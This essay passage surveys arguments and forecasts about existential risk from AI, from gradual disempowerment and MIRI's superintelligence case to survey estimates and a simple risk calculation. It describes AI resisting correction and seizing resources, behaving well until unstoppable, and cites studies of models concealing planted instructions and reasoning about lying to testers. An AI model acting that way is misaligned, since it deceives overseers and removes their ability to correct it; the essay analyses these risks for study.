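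The process could start earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI working alone. Such a team might win business because it is faster, even if the AI's influence made its work reflect human values less well. Near-term AI could therefore do some of the damage, though the catastrophe would count as AGI doom if AGI completed it.

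### Which harms would last

The early steps in these arguments have the most evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and researchers have found governments using AI surveillance in every major region. There is much less evidence that such harms build up into something worse.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why this evidence is hard to get. Anyone can copy a chatbot's dangerous answer and examine it, but a slow change in a user's judgement leaves no such record. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may be using it because they were already isolated. These difficulties don't show that the harm is absent, as Li and colleagues rightly say, or that it is present. The paper doesn't claim that accumulated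 harms are as severe as existential threats.

To be existential, the damage would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as disempowered only if they lose their meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Most present harms don't meet that standard. Voters can remove a government that handles unemployment badly, and a court can stop an agency from using a discriminatory program.

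A police state is harder to undo. Present AI can help a dictator find his opponents, but he still needs officers to arrest them, and those officers could change sides. Replacing most of the officers would probably take much more capable AI and many robots.

### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as people noticing what is happening to them and organising to resist it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The decline is also unlikely to happen at the same pace everywhere, because countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the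 United States and a tradition of protecting workers, while China's government keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI.

This is a serious objection to any account in which people passively let society collapse. But resistance doesn't always work, and Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict, so people's reactions might add to the danger. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so the objection is much stronger while AI still depends on human workers than it would be if machines could do nearly everything.

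Steady progress in AI could still change the economy suddenly, leaving people little time to adapt. That would make it harder to respond to problems as they emerged, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues people could do with help from powerful AI. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry whose firms can employ people, AI or both. Under some assumptions, firms slowly reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. Under others, each firm uses only people or only AI, and the human firms all disappear once AI production becomes cheaper. In the second case, a government watching employment figures might see little change until it was too late to prepare.

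### If AI progress stopped today

Even if nobody ever built a model more capable than today's, some of the harms would continue to grow, because people would keep finding new uses for the existing models.

Most of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument would hold, because they deliberately avoid assuming AGI. Governments could still use AI for propaganda, surveillance and weapons. But the arms race would be somewhat less urgent, since neither side could hope to win it with a better model.

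Part of Kasirzadeh's argument would still hold. A cyberattack could still hit a society that had become poorer and more distrustful, but her 2040 scenario also includes AI that handles its own maintenance and creative development. It is unclear how many jobs existing models could take over once firms had learnt to use them properly.

If AI stopped improving, gradual disempowerment would probably stall. Firms and governments would still need people for a lot of work, and legislators would have decades to write rules for the technology.

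Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will be "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. It could bring enormous changes, but it would not be something like a separate, superintelligent species. If they are right, AI could still worsen wars and epidemics, but it would be much less likely to make people unnecessary.

### Grave harms and existential ones

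A harm can be very serious, and worth fixing, without threatening humanity's survival. If a faulty program cuts off a disabled woman's benefits, she may lose her home, and the injustice is just as great if existential risk stays the same. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that work on bias, surveillance and economic harm belongs to AI safety alongside work on catastrophes, and that people should judge all these efforts on their merits.

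Something can raise existential risk before it visibly hurts anyone. A loss of trust between two nuclear powers, for example, might do no obvious damage for years, yet matter far more to humanity's survival than an unfair lending program. The lending program might ruin thousands of families and have almost no effect on existential risk. Some problems do immediate harm and could also raise existential risk. False claims about vaccines kill people in an ordinary epidemic, and the distrust they leave behind could make a much worse one harder to stop.

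## Why superintelligence might be the greater danger, and the case against

AI short of superintelligence would probably leave survivors, and most of its slower harms would need a long run of bad luck to become permanent. Many people think superintelligence could end humanity much more directly. Their argument has four premises:

1. People will build superintelligence.
2. Its goals may not be ours.
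3. If they aren't, it would try to gain resources and would resist correction.
4. It could overpower us.

If all four are true, AGI doom is likely. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends each at length. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence.

### How the argument works

The leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can do, and there is little reason to expect progress to stop there. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to far surpassing every human Go player in three days. Developers can also give an AI more computing power by adding chips, whereas human brains couldn't easily evolve to be larger because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

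Here, a system has a goal if it keeps steering events towards some outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning, and an AI that could finish a difficult year-long project would need similar persistence. Developers train a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once kept people well nourished, but it now leads them to eat junk food.

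Almost any goal is easier for an AI system to achieve with more money, energy and computers, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off or changes its goal. A capable system would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid correction, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. Such a system could kill people without being hostile to them, for example by covering the planet with machinery that gave off too much heat for anything to live.

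To show why a superintelligence would win, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. In a week they would do almost two hundred years of thinking. Experiments take time, so they would make less than two hundred years of progress, but they might still develop weapons and machines that nobody else could match.

### What makes this danger different

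A superintelligence could predict what its opponents would do and prepare for it, whereas a virus can't anticipate efforts to contain it and a terrorist is usually no cleverer than the police. RAND's researchers had trouble seeing how a pandemic would reach people on remote islands, but a superintelligence would know about the islands before it attacked. It might also behave perfectly until nobody could stop it, so there would be no failed first attack to warn people.

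The damage from a superintelligence takeover is also much more likely to be permanent, because survivors would have much less chance of rebuilding. A nuclear war ends, and a disease eventually runs out of people to infect, but a superintelligence that had taken over would still be there.

Finally, people might not get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't learn from one that kills them. Testing weaker systems helps only up to a point, because a system with no chance of taking over may behave differently from one with a real chance. MIRI compares such tests to watching how someone rules in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power.

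How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improved slowly, a weaker system might try to seize power and fail, and people could learn from the attempt.

### Dangerous even when it obeys

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be just as deadly as a rogue one. He thinks people have focused too much on whether machines will go rogue and too little on the power the machines would give to whoever controls them.

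People can use a deep understanding of nature for good or ill. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the medicine and electronics without the weapons. A superintelligence would make discoveries much faster. Some might be what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but one of his candidates is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of the scientists who were working towards mirror life have publicly given it up.

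A few people would want to use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, and a superintelligence could have given them the skill they lacked.

AI companies would presumably train their systems to refuse, but *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares this to trying to prevent fires by making matches safe. Societies control fire mostly by changing what surrounds the match, through building materials, inspections and alarms, and the United States spent over $300 billion on this in 2014. Safeguards on one AI don't help if someone else builds an AI without them. Nielsen also thinks much of the research that makes AI do what its users want brings the danger closer, because it makes AI easier to sell.

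One reader of the 2025 essay replied that developers could align a superintelligence to a rule against creating technologies that human institutions can't handle. That might work if there were only one superintelligence, or if everyone who had one used the same rule, but not if dozens of governments and companies chose their own rules. Nielsen accepts that superintelligence would also help defenders, but he expects defences to be slower because they often require a whole society to cooperate. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

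His argument also applies to weaker AI, such as a tool for designing viruses. But a superintelligence could search many more sciences for such recipes, so the danger would probably grow as AI improved.

### Gaps in the argument

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds holes in the premises about goals and power. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

An AI might have goals without pursuing them relentlessly. A system whose job is to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive and never consider seizing the world's factories. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who will do anything for the company, and they may want the same from machines. Grace also imagined that most demand might be for systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. That now looks less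 likely, because companies are working hard to build AI that can carry out long tasks by itself.

A superintelligence's goals might also be close enough to ours. People's values differ, and most of us could live with a future shaped by a decent stranger. Grace points out that AI has learned human faces so well that the ones it generates almost never lack a nose, and she thinks it might learn human values equally well. But developers can't yet check a system's motives by looking, as anyone can check a face. An AI could also understand human values without sharing them, as a good con man understands what his victims care about.

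Grace's strongest objections concern power. Humans dominate the planet largely because they share knowledge and cooperate, so even a genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day fetching a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI slightly cleverer than any one person would still be far less capable than a whole society, and it might have no money, legal rights or allies.

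This is a good reason to doubt that the first such AI would take over immediately. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover by superintelligence, which by definition outperforms human organisations as well as individuals.

Even a superintelligence might not find conquest worthwhile. Someone who wants a girlfriend would probably find it useful to rule the world, but he doesn't try because conquering the world would take far more effort than other ways of finding one. Whether conquest would be worthwhile for an AI depends on how easy it would be.

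Grace then restates the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't destroyed us. The obvious answer is that corporations are made of people, who need air and food and can refuse orders. Grace rightly replies that anyone making the argument should then state this difference. They need to show that a superintelligence could manage without people and that people couldn't restrain it as they can usually restrain a company.

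She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Most of her objections show only that a premise might be false, so they weaken the case for near-certainty more than the case for a moderate estimate.

### What existing AI shows

Critics often say that AI lacks the abilities the argument requires. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that models were still narrow, that nobody had seen one keep improving itself, and that people had come up with every major advance since 2023. He also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. The smaller gains were weak evidence even then, because gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%.

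A year later, the label "narrow" is hard to defend. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that AI has found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software this year, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. That length has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

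METR also found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration. People still run the research, so this isn't the fully automatic self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for, but it is what the early stages would look like.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He says simply making language models larger won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses self-improvement as an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't count against it, but he is right that faster research can still fail.

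Williams has considerable sympathy for the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction. If superintelligence were forty years away, people would have longer to make it safe, but it could still be extremely dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that AI can hide its intentions. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2024, researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. MIRI reports that the model concealed them during testing and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that its testers would release it. Apollo Research found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview later that year.

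These results show that a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. But Anthropic's researchers planted the secret instructions themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often a dangerous goal would arise by accident. Both models were also surpassed long ago, and neither can show whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity.

El Louadi is more hopeful about the evidence on behaviour. He takes models' tendency to flatter their users as a sign that they defer too much, and he says standard methods have enormously reduced the rate of catastrophic failures. MIRI would answer that good behaviour under supervision doesn't show what a system would do with real power. That may be true, but then almost nothing today's models do could count as evidence against MIRI's view, so the view depends heavily on theory.

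### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a rival species. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing AI methods, making useful products and adopting those products are separate stages that each take time. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because humans owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, and people will have AI tools too. They also think people can control AI without perfecting its goals, using methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system may access.

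AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, including the speed limits and the claim that control is enough without alignment. The argument from speed limits is weak on existential risk because different users adopt AI at different speeds. Hospitals and law firms may take decades, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready, and METR's findings suggest that such use is already speeding up progress. Slow adoption elsewhere would still help, since an AI could do less damage if few factories, power stations or weapons depended on it.

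Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still think there was a 10% chance of something far worse. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. That is a reason to be careful about policy, but it doesn't reduce the chance of the worse outcome.

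### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, ask optimists to explain how humanity will survive. They describe four main possibilities:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
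- Oversight: powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years.

They see problems with each story. A technical plateau would have to come early, because millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons could already be dangerous enough. A ban would have to last for millennia, even though any country could gain by breaking it. Alignment would only require an AI that didn't care about us, but if that AI left for space, its makers would go back to work on one that stayed and was useful. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because even a 0.1% chance of disaster each year (an invented figure) adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

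Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each one fails, assuming the earlier ones have, and multiply the results. If each has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

The table lists their five imaginary forecasters. Multiplying the failure rates of the two plateaus gives the probability that powerful AI is built, and multiplying the failure rates of alignment and oversight gives the probability of doom if it is built. These two products correspond roughly to the probability of AGI and the conditional risk.

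| Forecaster | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Powerful AI is built | Doom if built | Doom overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
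| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's overall figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because their estimates differ by a factor of nine at each of the four steps. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a 5–25% chance. They put the resulting probability of doom at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

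They think the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% confident that one of the plateaus will save us. To keep the overall risk below 5%, you would still need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed, since 20% × 25% is 5%.

The calculation is good for finding where two people disagree, but it can't show which of them is right. The result also depends on how many survival stories someone counts. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3%.

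People can also easily be too optimistic about the later steps. The estimate for oversight should be the chance that it catches an AI whose makers have already failed to give it safe goals, perhaps because the AI deceived them. Such an AI would probably be harder to catch than an average one.

Nielsen's argument raises a similar problem for alignment. Someone might put the chance of alignment at 50% because they think developers are that likely to make AI obedient, forgetting that a person could order an obedient AI to do something catastrophic. If that happened in one in five of the futures with obedient AI, the alignment fan's 50% would fall to 40%, and their overall probability of doom would rise from 21.6% to about 26%.

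## What forecasters and surveys say about the size of each risk

Real people disagree almost as widely as the five imaginary forecasters in Cappelen and colleagues' table. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases, and every published figure is a judgement. Nearly all of these judgements treat AI as a single danger rather than separating AI short of AGI from what comes later.

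### Ord's odds for the century

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely various dangers were to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave "unaligned artificial intelligence" about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war 1 in 1,000. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, so the ranges overlap. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a response from the same year, calls even this margin surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject.

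The response also points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He mostly describes a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual shift to a world run by AI, and people misusing very powerful systems. If his 1 in 10 leaves those out, his full estimate for AI should be higher. A plague that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help would presumably count as an engineered pandemic, so some of the risk from weaker AI may be counted in a different row of his table.

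By 2024 Ord thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths now looked unlikely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. He thought the risk from AI had fallen in some ways, because language models had absorbed a lot about human values and weren't inherently agents, but had risen in another, because the world's largest companies had begun racing each other to build them. The point about agents is less reassuring now that companies sell language models as agents. Ord described the direction of these changes but didn't produce a new table of odds.

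### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-term questions about politics and economics. They argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. Rose Hadshar and the Institute later published a summary of the results on AI.

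The Institute asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers beside Ord's figures, which cover the period to 2120 and include permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
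|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. If you divide the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe, about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it fits the RAND team's view that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

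The tournament's AI experts, about 30 people, gave median estimates of a 12% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it causes extinction. These are roughly six and eight times the superforecasters' figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, which makes it hard to know which group to believe. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The superforecasters who were best at this gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their skill at this may be a sign of good judgement about AI, but superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time talking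 to one another, so they may just know one another's opinions.

Discussion doesn't seem to resolve disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) note in *Why They Disagree* that months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

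### AI researchers and well-known names

Katja Grace, who doubts that doom is overwhelmingly likely, led the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and severe way. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round in 2024, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still uses the 2023 results for comparison with the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer was 50.5% before the event began. People who go to a talk about AI destroying humanity are probably more worried than most.

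Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of Grace's question. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on how it might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Their estimates could be too high or too low as a result, since they may not know the best arguments for worrying or the best replies.

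Famous people's estimates vary even more. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently gave 10–20% and called all such numbers wild guesses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10–25%, and Elon Musk about 20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

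Some of the most alarming statements of 2026 contain no precise figure. In September, Anthropic researchers said publicly that there was a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." Forbes Australia reported that in November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. These people know the technology well and think the danger is close, but "non-zero" could mean one in a million, and "high" could mean 20% or 80%.

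The disagreements are mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, not about present facts or values. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could do at the time, and both considered extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, but evidence on the second might come too late.

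### Slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most useful recent figures for comparing the risks from weaker and stronger AI. In May and June 2026 the Institute asked a standing panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe was, again meaning that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years. Panellists gave answers for a world where progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one where AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks.

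In the slow world, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid world, the figures for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid world, and about 30% in the slow one.

The scenarios only specify what AI can do in 2030, so the 2% is not the risk from weaker AI alone, and the 10% is not the risk from superintelligence alone. Someone in the slow scenario could still build AGI in 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the panel expects something like this. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it around 2050. Much of the 2% could therefore come from AGI that arrives after 2030.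 The 10% also includes any disasters that weaker systems cause before stronger ones arrive.

The estimate of 0.08% by 2030 has less of this problem, because AI in the slow world is only an assistant when the period ends. Of the estimates in these surveys, it comes closest to covering only AI short of AGI. However, it covers less than five years. Most catastrophes on this scale would also leave billions of people alive, so the existential risk must be smaller than 0.08%.

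AI has also advanced beyond the slow scenario in at least one important area, research. In the Institute's 2025 description of that scenario, AI rarely solved difficult problems in new ways, and scientific breakthroughs still came almost entirely from human-run laboratories. The advances in mathematics and computer security that Williams describes suggest that this description underestimated AI's progress in research. A year earlier, in November 2025, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* had criticized even the slow scenario for assuming too much progress.

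The panel thought a smaller AI disaster was likely, even though it considered a worldwide AI catastrophe unlikely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

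### Comparing kinds of AI danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks more finely than the other surveys, into 24 kinds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the kinds they knew about, estimating the chance that each would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody added further safeguards. The mean estimate was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misaligned AI. The means fell to 12% and 9% for a scenario in which governments and companies take sensible, cost-effective precautions.

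These estimates are much higher than the panel's, mainly because the threshold for catastrophe is lower. A risk counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments, which asked about roughly 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% for the same period.

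The survey suggests that experts consider misuse at least as likely as misalignment to cause a very large disaster in the next few years, but it doesn't show that they would rank the two the same way for extinction. It sorts dangers by how they happen rather than by how capable the AI is. Its highest-rated category, "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%, includes both a criminal using a model to design a weapon and a misaligned system copying itself across the internet.

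### One attempt to split the existential risk

A 2023 forum post, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, assumes that somebody builds AGI by 2070 and divides existential risk into catastrophes in which people lose control of the AGI and those in which they don't.

The calculation starts with two forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. The first was a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and the second was a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying them gives about 17%. The post then divides this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, which gives a 26% chance of an AGI catastrophe if AGI is built by then.

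Next, the post sets out 16 scenarios, which differ in how fiercely developers compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several come to dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario, its authors guess how often a catastrophe would involve losing control and how often humanity would recover. The results are:

| Out of 100 AGI catastrophes | People lose control | People keep control |
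|---|---|---|
| Existential | 22 | 23 |
| Recoverable | 13 | 42 |
| Total | 35 | 65 |

The 22% and 23% are shares of all AGI catastrophes, although the post misleadingly calls them the probability of existential catastrophe "given" loss of control and "given" no loss of control. The chance that an AGI catastrophe was existential would be 63% (22 out of 35) if people lost control and 35% (23 out of 65) if they kept it. The post multiplies the two shares by the 26% chance of an AGI catastrophe to get its final estimates, which are a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance without it, both assuming AGI by 2070.

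Every catastrophe in the 6.0% column involves AGI, including the pandemics, nuclear war and tyranny, so the figure is not an estimate for near-term AI. In these scenarios, the people in control use an AGI to design a plague or to stay in power forever, which is the danger Nielsen describes with his obedient superintelligence.

Dividing the 17% by the chance of AGI assumes that every AI catastrophe requires AGI. If weaker systems caused some of them, the 26% should be lower. The similarity between 5.7% and 6.0% is also weak evidence that the two dangers are equally large, because it depends on the authors' guesses about 16 imaginary futures, and they say they lacked the time to test their main claims rigorously.

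### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The time horizon alone can greatly change an estimate. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Their figure for 2100 is 3,800 times their figure for 2030. Ord's estimate covers the century ending in 2120, and the question for AI researchers has no end date.

How a forecast defines the outcome matters almost as much. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration used "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept a few billion humans comfortable wouldn't meet that definition, but it could count as "permanent and severe disempowerment" in the survey of AI researchers.

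Some estimates also assume that AGI arrives, while others allow that it may never arrive. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered had earlier given a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and they now gave a 1% chance of human extinction by that date. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The same people answered both questions, so the different figures don't show a disagreement between two groups. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the later question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction.

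The Harvard survey's organisers took their question from the survey of AI researchers but added one word, "unimpeded", which might lead respondents to assume a future without regulation.

The format of the answer can also change people's estimates. The November 2025 forum post describes a 2023 survey by the Institute in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second, a far larger gap than the one between superforecasters and experts. Format probably affects forecasters who spend months on a question less than this, but the difference between an estimate of 5% and one of 6% still means little.

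### Which danger comes first

Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI as a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Ord ranks engineered pandemics second, while the superforecasters rank nuclear war second.

Comparing the risk from weaker AI with the risk from superintelligence takes some guesswork. Biological weapons are the most plausible way for weaker AI to kill everyone, so the estimate for all engineered pandemics is a rough upper limit on the risk from that route, provided the forecasters counted AI-assisted attacks as pandemics. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is a third of his estimate for AI, and the superforecasters' is about one thirty-eighth of theirs. If most of the AI risk they estimate comes from AGI or superintelligence, both rate superintelligence as a much larger risk than weaker AI. The 2026 panel's answers support the same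 ranking, since its experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely.

This evidence mildly supports ranking superintelligence first, but gives almost no support for any particular ratio between the risks. The upper limit leaves out nuclear wars that AI helps to start and the slower harms that Kasirzadeh describes. The superforecasters also gave their pandemic figure in 2022, before AI could beat most virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. They gave it in a single survey after the tournament, without the usual debate, because the Institute had kept the question out of the tournament itself. Its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

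None of these surveys asked about the ratio directly. For example, a survey could ask for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe before anyone builds AGI, and the chance that it causes one afterwards.

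## Why an earlier catastrophe lowers the unconditional risk but not the conditional one

If a nuclear war ends civilisation in 2035, nobody will build AGI in 2040, so AGI can't cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of such a war therefore lowers the unconditional risk of an existential catastrophe from AGI. It doesn't lower the conditional risk, which covers only futures in which somebody builds AGI, because the war doesn't happen in those futures.

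### The basic calculation

Let c be the chance of an earlier catastrophe that permanently prevents AGI, and let d be the conditional risk. If nothing else would stop people from building AGI, the probability that they build it is 1 − c, so

unconditional risk = (1 − c) × d

Suppose d is 30% and c is 5%. With no threat of an earlier catastrophe, the unconditional risk would be 30%. With the threat, it is 95% × 30%, or 28.5%.

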